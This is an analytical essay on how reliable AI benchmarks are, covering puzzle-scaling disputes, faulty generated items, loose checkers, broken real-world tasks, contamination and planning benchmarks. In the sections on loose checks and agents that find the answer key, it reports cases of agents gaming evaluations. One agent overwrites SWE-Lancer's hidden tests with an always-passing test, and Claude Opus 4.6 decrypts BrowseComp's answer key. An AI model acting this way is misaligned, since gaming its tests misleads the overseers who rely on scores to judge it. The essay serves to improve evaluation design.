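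Lawsen's further argument, that the models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, is too generous to them. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave River Crossing puzzles to o4-mini without letting it run code. It failed on solvable cases, such as five pairs with a boat that holds three, and sometimes confidently called them "logically impossible". A model's calling an unsolvable puzzle impossible is therefore little evidence that it recognised the puzzle as unsolvable. A fair test would mix solvable and unsolvable puzzles, as Bentham and Srikumar did with their unanswerable questions. When Khan and colleagues let o4-mini and GPT-4o run Python, both solved the puzzles they tried with two to five pairs.

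In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. In their reply to critics, they wrote that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, but did not say that the removed puzzles had no solution. They also noted that most models already failed with three pairs and a boat of two, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move around the fourth crossing. The impossible puzzles therefore made the collapse look more extensive than the evidence supported, but did not cause it.

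### Did the models run out of space?

The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi is harder to settle. The solver moves a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about 10 tokens, and Khan and colleagues estimate 8. At those rates, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take 33,000 to 41,000 tokens, but the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take 66,000 to 82,000, which exceeds the limit. Puzzles with more than 12 disks were therefore impossible to answer in the required format, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them from the revised version.

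This cannot explain why the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, since eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens. The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain it by putting the limit at six or seven disks. It assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step, so the number of tokens needed grew with the square of the number of moves. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this. That version also stated 5 tokens per move while its formulas used 10. In the second version, Lawsen corrected both errors, put the limit at 12 to 13 disks, and acknowledged that most models failed well before it.

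Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the comment's writing, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as having intended it as "obvious satire". This doesn't affect the River Crossing objection, which anyone can verify, but it is a reason to look closely at the rest of the comment.

Lawsen's remaining argument is that the models chose to stop. The main evidence is an output from someone else's replication, in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits to running too few trials for proper statistics. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out by hand, which the original test measured. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt,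 the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

Khan and colleagues suggest that small slips accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it gets all *m* moves right with probability *p*^*m*. Even at 99.99% per move, the chance of a perfect answer for 13 disks is 44%. This is a sensible baseline, but it does not seem to fit the smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%. At that rate it should have solved eight disks about two times in three, but its actual accuracy was close to zero, so it must have made more slips per move on the larger puzzle.

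The finding that holds up is that these models failed to follow a long procedure correctly while they still had plenty of space. The reason is less clear. On eight disks, the first illegal move came around move 40 or 50, so a model may have lost its place, or it may have given up and filled in the list carelessly. The models also wrote less working on the hardest puzzles, which fits either explanation. Four puzzles are far too few to support the wider conclusion about barriers to reasoning.

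The prompt for another puzzle, Blocks World, did not match its check. The puzzle involves rearranging stacks of blocks, and the original prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, but the simulator accepted any legal solution. Lawsen notes that finding the shortest solution can be far harder than finding a good one, so a model that followed the instruction may have done extra work that did not improve its score. The revised prompt asks only for a sequence of moves.

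### Error rates in generated mathematics

The VeRA paper directly measured the error rate of its system, which turns published maths problems into item families. Six auditors solved the questions without seeing the code. When their answers differed from the program's, a senior auditor settled the disagreement, and the team rejected any item still in doubt.

The auditors accepted all 220 items that kept the original computation and changed only the values or wording. Eleven of these restated published problems, which leaves 209 new items with no errors. If the items are independent and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)^209. The 1.4% bound given earlier is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to about 5%.

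The bound is an average across families, and the auditors saw only one or two items from each. An answer program that fails on one input in ten would pass an audit of two items 81% of the time. A tester who drew 1,000 items from that family would get about 100 with wrong computed answers. The bound supports using fresh items from across the whole set, but not relying on any single family.

The auditors did not check the grade-school problems. Cheng and colleagues instead counted the questions that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got wrong, reasoning that such questions are often faulty. These made up 2.12% of the published problems and 0.76% of the new ones, which suggests that rewriting removed more flaws than it added. But GPT-5 also wrote the programs that compute the answers. If it misread a problem the same way when writing the code and when answering, its answer would match the wrong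 label and the count would miss the error.

Items with a changed computation had many more faults. The auditors accepted 1,733 of 2,299 at first, or 75.4%. The acceptance rate was 90% for problems from one half of the 2024 AIME and 64% for AMO-Bench, the olympiad collection. It was 54% for the 50 AMO-Bench items that a judge model had picked as the hardest. The auditors found values that made a problem trivial, answer programs that mishandled the boundary between whole numbers and fractions, and questions with two readings for which the code computed only one answer.

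Because each item is linked to its code, the system could repair most faults by correcting the program, rewriting the question or narrowing the range of values. The auditors then checked the repaired items again. This recovered 454 items and raised the accepted share to 95.1%, while the other 112 remained unusable. The 95.1% was reached after expert review, so the share for new items of this kind generated without review would probably be closer to 75%.

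### Passing by doing nothing

In τ-bench, an agent plays a customer-service worker who can look up and change records in a database. Some airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the original. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%.

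The individual verdicts are defensible, since the database should stay unchanged, but the score treats an agent that refuses the request the same as one that does nothing. A checker could separate the two by requiring the agent to state that the request is not allowed, much as WebArena-Verified requires a declared outcome. Another 2% of the airline tasks checked only whether the reply contained certain text from the database, so an agent that printed the entire database would also pass them.

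Loose checks raised scores on several other benchmarks. KernelBench asks models to write fast programs for graphics chips and compares their output with a reference program's on random inputs. The inputs varied in their values but never in their shape or memory layout, which inflated the share of programs judged correct by about 31 percentage points. In CVE-Bench, agents attack deliberately vulnerable websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The checker looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere, even where it never ran. This made scores 32.5% too high.

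SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming tasks, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the same machine as the agent. Without the password, an agent could not read the tests, but it could list the archive's files and replace them with a test that always passes. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% this way without completing a single task.

Checks can also become wrong over time. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. The checks may have been right when they were written, so a review then might not have caught the problem.

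### Tests that come from real projects

Benchmarks built from real software projects check answers with tests that programmers wrote for their own purposes. In 2024, OpenAI had people review the tasks in one such benchmark, SWE-bench, to keep the reliable ones, which became SWE-bench Verified. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which incorrect code could pass the tests for 5.2% of the remaining tasks. They also report that weak tests had made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Acceptance by a project's maintainers is a stricter standard than passing the tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, citing design faults and contamination, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

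OpenAI later audited the replacement too and withdrew the recommendation. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then examined each flagged task in its original code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their labels marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true share may be higher.

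Some tests demanded details that the prompt never mentioned, such as a particular way of implementing a feature. Some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These faults make correct work fail. In other tasks, the tests covered too little, so incomplete work passed. The engineers named insufficient coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers and agents often disagreed about the type of fault, but "sound" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task.

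The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, which implies that at least 14 points of the top score came from broken tasks. Tasks with lax tests can account for about 9 of those points. For the rest, the model must have met requirements that the prompt left out or misdescribed. It may have guessed them from the surrounding code or seen the project's real solution in training. A high score on a faulty benchmark therefore doesn't show that the faults are harmless.

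Scientific tasks have similar problems. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a system that uses language models to look for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment. BenchGuard found one defect in each of 12 tasks in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed several times. The creators confirmed all 12 defects. One task told the agent to analyse a heart recording in one file, but the reference solution used another file. Another asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searched for a drug's ordinary name, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

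Seven of the 12 defects were in the instructions, four in the reference solutions and one in a grading script. The 12% defect rate is a minimum, because no one has an independent list of every defect in the benchmark.

These rates come from different kinds of audit, so they are only roughly comparable, but the differences are large and have a plausible explanation. A VeRA item that keeps its original computation starts from a precise problem with a known answer, whereas in a software or science task someone has to translate an informal request into a check, and people who already know the solution tend to leave things out.

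### What each safeguard can catch

A reference solver is a program that solves each item and submits the result to the checker. If the checker accepts the result, the item has a solution and the check accepts at least one correct answer. A simple search would have exposed the impossible River Crossing puzzles. A solver held to the models' 64,000-token limit would also have exposed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 13 or more disks. A reference solver cannot show that the checker accepts other correct answers or rejects wrong ones. It can also solve an item with faulty instructions by relying on knowledge the question doesn't give. The reference solution for the heart-recording task ran without trouble because its author knew which file to open.

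A designer can test for the opposite error, wrong answers marked correct, by running trivial agents, such as one that does nothing, one that always gives the same answer, and one that prints everything it can find. This takes almost no effort and would have revealed the 38% score on τ-bench before publication. Trivial agents would have missed the loophole in SWE-Lancer, though, because finding that kind takes a person or a capable model that is trying to cheat.

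Having experts solve the questions independently catches mismatches between a question's wording and its code, which running the code cannot reveal. This works best when the experts see only the question, as VeRA's auditors did, because someone who reads the reference solution first may fill gaps in the instructions without noticing. Tu and colleagues suggest that benchmark creators make this mistake because they are anchored to their own solution. Generated benchmarks are meant to avoid the expense of expert time, so in practice experts see only a sample and can miss a fault that affects one input in ten.

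Language models can audit every item cheaply. Tu and colleagues spent under $23 to run five models over all 102 ScienceAgentBench tasks. To see how much such audits miss, they used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, in which experts had independently corrected 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of the 24 exactly, and the five together identified 20. All five also noticed an issue the experts had missed, in which one reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned.

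The five models produced 383 findings on those 50 tasks, including false alarms, minor complaints and many duplicates, and someone had to sort through them. Models can also make the same mistake as the model that wrote the item, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the simulated retail chain.

Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the results for outliers that may point to errors, such as easy tasks that every agent fails. In CVE-Bench, agents succeeded at one type of attack so consistently that the team looked for a bug. They found that the agents could reach the target server directly, without attacking anything, and closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

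Generated families make this kind of search easier, because a faulty program's wrong answers follow a pattern. With the mistyped < in the meeting-slot program, strong models would disagree with the stored answers mainly on calendars where the right slot ends exactly when someone's free period does. Once a designer notices the pattern, changing one character corrects the whole family.

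## Does drawing new questions stop models from scoring by memory?

Even a flawless answer program cannot distinguish an answer the model worked out from one it recalled. Contamination means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data or were available to it during the test. Avoiding contamination is one of the main reasons to generate questions, and some models have clearly memorized fixed tests.

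*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. After one problem from the coding test HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in the set, with the official solutions and a typo ("examble") from the original. In all, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, complete with answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8% of the same two sets. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised, and new questions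 are a fairer test of whether it can.

### What a new seed removes

A model can be familiar with a test in three ways.

| Familiarity with | What the model has met in training | Example from the meeting-slot family | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item | This question and its answer | Ann, Ben and Cem's calendars, with "15:00 to 16:00" | A new seed |
| The item family | Other items from the same template and generator | Thousands of other calendars from the same generator | A family that nobody has trained on |
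| The solution method | Other problems that yield to the same approach | Textbook exercises on overlapping time periods | A problem that needs a different approach |

Fresh draws remove only familiarity with the item. They don't always manage even that, since a small family soon repeats itself.

How much each kind matters depends on the claim being made. If a model has memorised that Ann, Ben and Cem can meet at 15:00, its correct answer is no evidence of how it would handle another calendar. Familiarity with a method is hardly a fault, since education is largely meant to teach methods. Familiarity with a question family is harder to judge. A model drilled on the generator may be good at finding slots in lists of free periods but poor at finding them in an email thread, and testing it with more seeds would not reveal this.

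*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also looked for this sort of drilling. It compared scores on 89 coding tasks before and after small changes to their requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper interprets these drops as a sign that the models overfit to the familiar tasks, but the changed tasks may also be harder. The same uncertainty applies to every comparison between an old question and a new one.

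### Fresh versions of competition problems

VeRA allows a more careful comparison. Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models on four sets of published problems and on fresh versions that require the same computation. Each model answered every question five times.

| Benchmark | Difficulty and circulation | Original problems | Fresh versions | Change in points | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
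| GSM8K | Easy, very widely circulated | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard, much less used | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | Hard, widely circulated for a shorter time | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | Hard, widely circulated | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 | 16 of 16 |

GSM8K and Beyond-AIME serve as controls. If rewriting alone made problems harder, scores on Beyond-AIME should also have fallen, because its problems were rewritten in the same way and are at least as hard as the hardest in AIME. If wide circulation were enough to cause a drop, scores on GSM8K should have fallen furthest. Scores fell only on problems that are both hard and widely circulated, and they fell twice as far on the older AIME as on the newer one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models scored well on AIME 2024 partly because they were familiar with its problems.

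The drop also changed the models' ranking. GLM-4.6 fell from joint fourth on the original AIME 2024 problems to twelfth on the fresh ones, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points.

The models may have seen GSM8K even though their scores barely changed on the rewritten questions. They can solve grade-school problems without help from memory, so having seen the questions would raise their scores little. The comparison measures how much memory inflates a score, so a thoroughly leaked benchmark will pass if it is easy. Rewriting also seems to have removed some faulty GSM8K questions, which would raise scores slightly and could hide a drop of about a point.

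### Is familiarity the right explanation?

The new values might simply be harder. The people who write AIME problems pick numbers that work out by hand and lead to a whole number from 0 to 999. A generator doesn't have to, and one fresh version of the triangle problem has the answer 11,748. Cheng and colleagues describe one failure that fits this explanation and another that looks more like memory. Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed the version with a 12-sided polygon, which takes more work because it requires cases with up to six purple corners instead of four. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking solved a problem about placing chips on a 5×5 grid but failed a version with a far smaller 1×2 grid, which it treated as 2×2.

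Cheng and colleagues also found that the edits to the two AIME years were about equal in size. They acknowledge that the size of an edit does not measure how much harder it makes a problem. Beyond-AIME answers the objection better, but it contains different problems, and perhaps their numbers were never as carefully chosen.

Another weakness is the small number of problems. The 95% confidence interval for the AIME 2024 drop runs from 11.4 to 17.0 points, but it reflects variation between models, not between problems. All 16 models answered the same 60 fresh questions, so a few families that happened to get harder would lower every score. The 14.21-point drop equals about 4.3 of the 30 original problems, and the gap between the two years equals only about two problems.

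GPT-5 wrote the new questions and was also one of the 16 models tested. This gave it no visible advantage on AIME 2024, where its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 74.7%, slightly more than average. Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models as writers. Mean accuracy fell by 12.8 points on AIME 2024 and 6.9 on AIME 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, and by 15.1 and 6.3 with Claude Opus 4.6. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of one writer. But all three writers started from the same 60 problems, so the repeats don't rule out that the 2024 problems are simply the kind that become harder when their numbers change.

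*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the original AIME exams of 2024 and 2025, without changing any values in the problems, and used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition. This comparison and the tests that draw new values have different weaknesses, but both suggest that scores on AIME 2024 are inflated. New contests are not entirely safe from memorization either, since eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems were already online in similar form, though most of these were among the easier ones.

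Fresh versions can also understate the effect of memory. In the triangle problem, the answer is always 6*Rr*, so a model that has memorised the published solution can put the new radii into that formula and get every fresh version right. Its score then doesn't drop, even though it relied on memory. Balunovic and colleagues point out more generally that altered problems still rely on the same reasoning patterns.

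For future work, Cheng and colleagues propose a cleaner test that compares an old set of problems with one published after every model's training data ended. Changing the values should lower scores only on the old set if familiarity is the cause, but on both sets if the new values are harder. For now, familiarity seems the most likely main cause of the AIME 2024 result, but the 14-point drop does not measure how much familiarity contributed.

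### What became of GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known earlier test of this kind, compared 25 models' scores on the GSM8K questions behind its templates with their scores on the new versions. For 21 of the models, the original score was towards the top of the range of scores on the new versions, often more than one standard deviation above the centre. The paper suggested contamination as one explanation. The drop was larger for models such as Gemma2-9B and Phi-3 and negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. Changing the numbers in a question affected scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect.

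*GSM-Symbolic* also added irrelevant details to questions. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the total, but o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Details like this cut accuracy by up to 65%, and the paper hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data.

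Later work has weakened this conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a statistically significant change between the original questions and the new versions. They also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals, although *GSM-Symbolic* had reported no significant increase in the range. Once they accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. The deficit of one small model, phi-2, disappeared when it could write code to do the sums, which suggests that its trouble was arithmetic. For two others, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they found was patterns learned in training.

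A non-significant result does not rule out a drop, especially with only 100 original questions to compare against. The retest also covered only open models with under 30 billion parameters, and stronger models seem to cope better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) made seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems. Distracting text still hurt performance, but only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed. Together with VeRA's flat result on GSM8K, this suggests that the drops in *GSM-Symbolic* came partly from larger numbers and partly from the limits of 2024's models. Those drops are weak evidence about whether language models can reason at all.

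### An experiment that invites a leak

All these comparisons use tests that may already have leaked. PARAMETR-Bench, an independent researcher's set of generated data-analysis tasks for agents, is meant to detect a leak as it happens. Its four main tasks come from physics. In one, agents must read a detector's layout from an image before analysing particle data. A model judge grades each run against criteria that the generator fills in with the correct values.

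The researcher drew two sets of items from the same generator at the same difficulty. She or he posted one set online, with its seeds, input data and correct answers, where web crawlers are likely to collect it, and kept the other private. If a future model has trained on the public items, it should score higher on them than on the private ones. To provide a baseline, the researcher tested models available in May 2026 on both sets.

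The experiment has no result yet. The researcher expected to return to the question after about a year, once developers had trained new models on more recent web data. The experiment may also fail to detect a modest leak, because each set has only 16 items, four seeds for each of four tasks. The roughly 1,900 pass-or-fail criteria add less evidence than their number suggests, because criteria within an item depend on one another. In a pilot with one seed per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% when it could take 10 turns and 65% when it could take 15, so differences of that size can occur without any leak.

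A null result would also be hard to interpret, because nobody outside a lab can confirm that the public items entered its training data. The design can detect only familiarity with specific items. The generator's code is public too, so a developer could train a model on thousands of new draws, which would raise scores on both sets equally and leave no gap.

### When the generator becomes training material

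*GSM-Symbolic* and VeRA address leaked questions. A public generator also makes it easy to train a model on questions from the same source as the test, and doing so may even be sensible, since a program that grades answers can also supply rewards. *BeyondBench* (2025) measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on items drawn with one seed and testing it on items drawn with another. Its score rose from 36.12% to 57.4%. When the same model was trained directly on the test questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, its MATH score rose from 52.4% to 97.8%.

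*BeyondBench* presents this as evidence of resistance to cheating, because the model could improve only by learning how to solve the tasks. That is fair for memorised answers, but someone comparing two models would still see a 21-point lead for the one trained on the generator, even with a new seed. Whether the lead reflects a broader skill depends on how far the training carries over to other tasks.

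Stojanovski and colleagues tested this with Reasoning Gym. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a still smaller model, on several task families from one domain, then tested it on a held-out family from the same domain. Its score rose by 11.7 points to 16.7% in algebra, by 6.3 points to 96.0% in arithmetic, and from 0 to 3.3% in games. Each test set had only 50 problems, so the smaller gains, such as 2 points on Reasoning Gym's cognition tasks, could easily be noise.

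Training in one domain sometimes raised scores more in another. After training on algorithmic tasks, the model's algebra score rose from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. But training on algebra or on games lowered scores on ARC-style grid puzzles by about 2 points, and training on logic lowered scores on games by 0.8 points. Stojanovski and colleagues see the gains as evidence of transferable reasoning skill. The gains may instead come partly from the model learning to work through a problem and present an answer that the checker could read. Game training gives the most reason to suspect this, because the model stopped improving at games early on, yet its algebra score rose by 21.8 points.

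Results on established benchmarks are more mixed. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on Reasoning Gym's maths tasks. Both gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, less than the standard error of about 1.2. On MATH, Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.1 points and Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7. The larger gain may be unreliable, because Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the Qwen2.5 models' original training data included widely used benchmarks. Wu and colleagues therefore built a generator of new arithmetic problems that the models could not have seen. On these, models improved steadily only when their training rewarded correct answers, and not when the rewards were random or wrong.

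What a model learns from training on a generator can carry over to other tasks, but how much varies from nothing to a lot and is hard to predict. Training can even do harm, as when training on IFEval-style rules made the small model's general answers worse. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers who train on generated families document it and hold out either new draws or whole families. Held-out draws test whether a model can repeat a familiar computation on new values, while held-out families test computations it has not practised. Outsiders can hold out little from a public library, so testers who want unfamiliar families have to write some and keep them private.

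### Agents that find the answer key

Contamination can also happen during the test. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records a case in which the agent worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a fixed set of hard web-search questions, then found and decrypted the answers. Lee and colleagues cite such behaviour as a reason to generate questions on demand, since a newly written question has no answer key on the web.

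The effect on the published score was small. Anthropic, which makes the model, searched its runs again with a better detection method and found 11 more questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the team's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. It is more worrying that the first search missed these cases, because a less careful tester would have counted them all as successful research.

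If a benchmark's generator and seed are both public, an agent that can run code can reproduce the answers, so generating questions helps against such an agent only if the seed stays secret. Testers can choose the seed when the test starts and keep both it and the answer program on a machine the agent cannot reach.

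## How do generated tests compare with hand-annotated planning benchmarks?

In a planning task, a solver must find a set of choices or a sequence of actions that reaches a goal without breaking any rules. Researchers have built planning benchmarks both with and without human annotators, often for the same kind of task, so comparing them is a good way to see what annotation contributes.

### How TravelPlanner works

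*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the hand-annotated benchmark that many later trip-planning tests are compared with. It contains 1,225 travel requests. For each one, an agent searches a closed database of nearly four million records of flights, rooms, restaurants and attractions, then writes a day-by-day plan.

The requests start out much like generated items. A program draws a departure city, a destination and dates at random. Three-day trips visit one city, five-day trips two and seven-day trips three. Easy requests involve one traveller and a budget. Medium ones involve two to eight travellers and add a requirement about cuisine, room type or house rules. Hard ones contain three requirements, which may include a ban on flying or driving. GPT-4 then writes each request from these values. In an example from its instructions, Gulfport, Charlotte, 5 to 7 March 2022, one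 person and $1,800 become a one-sentence request for a three-day trip.

Twenty graduate students then wrote a plan for each request, at about 12 minutes and 80 cents per plan. The 1,225 plans took about 245 hours and cost $980, or $4 an hour. A student's plan counted only if it passed the script that grades the agents. Xie and colleagues then reviewed every request and plan. They also reset each budget using the cost of the student's plan, because their initial budgets came from rules of thumb and might have been too generous.

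To grade an agent, GPT-4-Turbo first converts its written plan into a fixed structure, and a script then applies two groups of rules. The eight commonsense constraints apply to every trip:

- everything in the plan exists in the database
- nothing essential is missing, such as a room for the night
- each day's activities are in that day's city
- the route between cities makes sense
- no restaurant appears twice
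- no attraction appears twice
- the means of transport do not conflict, as flying and driving one's own car would
- each stay is at least as long as the room's minimum

The five hard constraints cover the budget, house rules, room type, cuisine and transport, and each applies only if the request mentions it.

Let *P* be the set of plans and *Cₚ* the constraints that apply to plan *p*. The benchmark reports two pass rates for each group of constraints:

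micro pass rate = (constraints passed, added up over all plans) / Σ*ₚ* |*Cₚ*|

macro pass rate = (plans that pass every constraint in *Cₚ*) / |*P*|

Suppose three plans are each checked against the eight commonsense constraints. One passes all eight, and the other two break one each. The micro rate is 22/24, or 92%, but the macro rate is 1/3. The final pass rate is stricter, since it counts only plans that satisfy every constraint in both groups.

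When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo all the information it needed in advance, its plans for the 1,000 test requests passed 80.6% of the commonsense rules (the micro rate), and 15.2% of the plans passed all eight (the macro rate). They interpret such gaps as a failure to consider constraints together. But independent errors would produce most of the gap, since a model that passed each rule independently 80.6% of the time would pass all eight only 0.806⁸, or 18%, of the time.

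### What the students' plans are for

The grading script tests an agent's plan against the constraints and does not compare it with the students' plans, so a plan can use different flights, hotels and restaurants and still pass. The students' plans prove that every request has at least one solution, and they keep the budgets tight.

A student who finds a plan for $1,700 has shown that the cheapest plan costs at most that much, but a cheaper one may exist. Only a search of the alternatives would show how close $1,700 is to the minimum.

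The plans also don't record what a good holiday looks like. The students had to satisfy the script, and the database gave them little basis for choosing by taste. Xie and colleagues took restaurants and rooms from public datasets and assigned them to cities at random, along with random house rules. They set each flight's price by multiplying its distance by a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5. In one sample plan, the travellers spend two nights in Charlotte in a room described as "in Bushwick", a New York neighbourhood.

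### From 0.6% to 65.6%

In 2024, the best agent that had to look up its own information used GPT-4-Turbo and had a final pass rate of 0.6%, which is one passing plan across the 180 validation requests. In May 2026, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues reported 65.6% on the same requests in *State-Centric Decision Process*. The next best system in their comparison, ATLAS, scored 44.4%.

Most of this gain came from the scaffold around the model. The 65.6% result used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, while a plain agent running on the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 7.2%. The scaffold splits a plan into conditions and checks them one at a time. Before the model chooses, it also filters out options that would break the budget or another constraint. The share of the system's plans that passed every check equals the share that met all the commonsense constraints, so every failed plan broke at least one of these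 eight rules, which are not stated in the request.

Another approach pairs a language model with a constraint solver. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) uses Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints, and gives it up to 30 minutes per request. *TravelPlanner* is one of the paper's tests. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that solver-based methods soon solved TravelPlanner. Solvers can do this because a rule exact enough for a script to check is usually exact enough for a solver to search on, once a model has translated the request. A TravelPlanner score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tools the agent had.

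### Can a program prove that a solution exists?

If the students' main job was to prove that each request has a solution, a program might do it instead. Programs do this routinely in automated planning, a field much older than language models. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) contains about 26,250 prompts built from the field's standard problems. A classical planning problem consists of a domain, a starting state and a goal. The domain lists the possible actions, each with preconditions and effects. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, a hand can put down a block only if it is holding that block, and afterwards the block is on the table and the hand is empty.

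For each domain, people supply the formal description, a random problem generator, and a text template for every action and fact. A search program called a planner then solves each problem, which proves that the problem is solvable.

A plan can also pass without matching the planner's solution. In one example, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The planner needs four actions: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4 used six because it also moved red to the table unnecessarily. A validator carried out GPT-4's plan step by step and passed it because it reached the goal. The same plan would fail PlanBench's separate test of finding the plan with the lowest total action cost.

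Chen, Moradipari and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Trip Planning Optimization Application*, compute the best answer as well as a valid one. Their dataset, TOP, has 500 questions about 50 places in a city, with stored driving times for every pair of places at four times of day. The time spent at a stop is

*D* = *B* + (*p*/100) × *B*

where *B* is the usual time for that type of place and *p* is an index of how busy it is. A café has a *B* of 5 minutes, so at an index of 60 the stop takes 8 minutes. For the hardest questions, a program lists the possible itineraries, adds up the driving and stopping times, and keeps the shortest one that meets the constraints. A trip to one of 9 cafés, one of 6 gyms and one of 7 markets, in any order, has 9 × 6 × 7 × 3! = 2,268 versions, which a computer can compare almost instantly.

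This guarantees that no itinerary in the data is better than the stored answer, which a student's plan can't guarantee. But people had to write a template and a matching procedure for each of 16 types of question, and Chen and colleagues say that these procedures take a lot of human effort and time. Each procedure works only for its own template. The questions also treat the shortest trip as the best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers weigh time against other things, such as energy use, and say they chose a single goal so that every question would have a definite answer.

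Another approach is to build each task around its solution, as *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does for 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks. Each task starts from a skeleton, such as two cities and a date, and gains personal requirements, such as a flight after 7:00. It then gains obstacles that the agent must discover, such as a closed attraction or coupon rules that make a basket with a higher list price cheaper overall. The system adjusts the database until exactly one best solution remains. A language model writes the request, and experts check the language, the logic and whether the solution can be reached.

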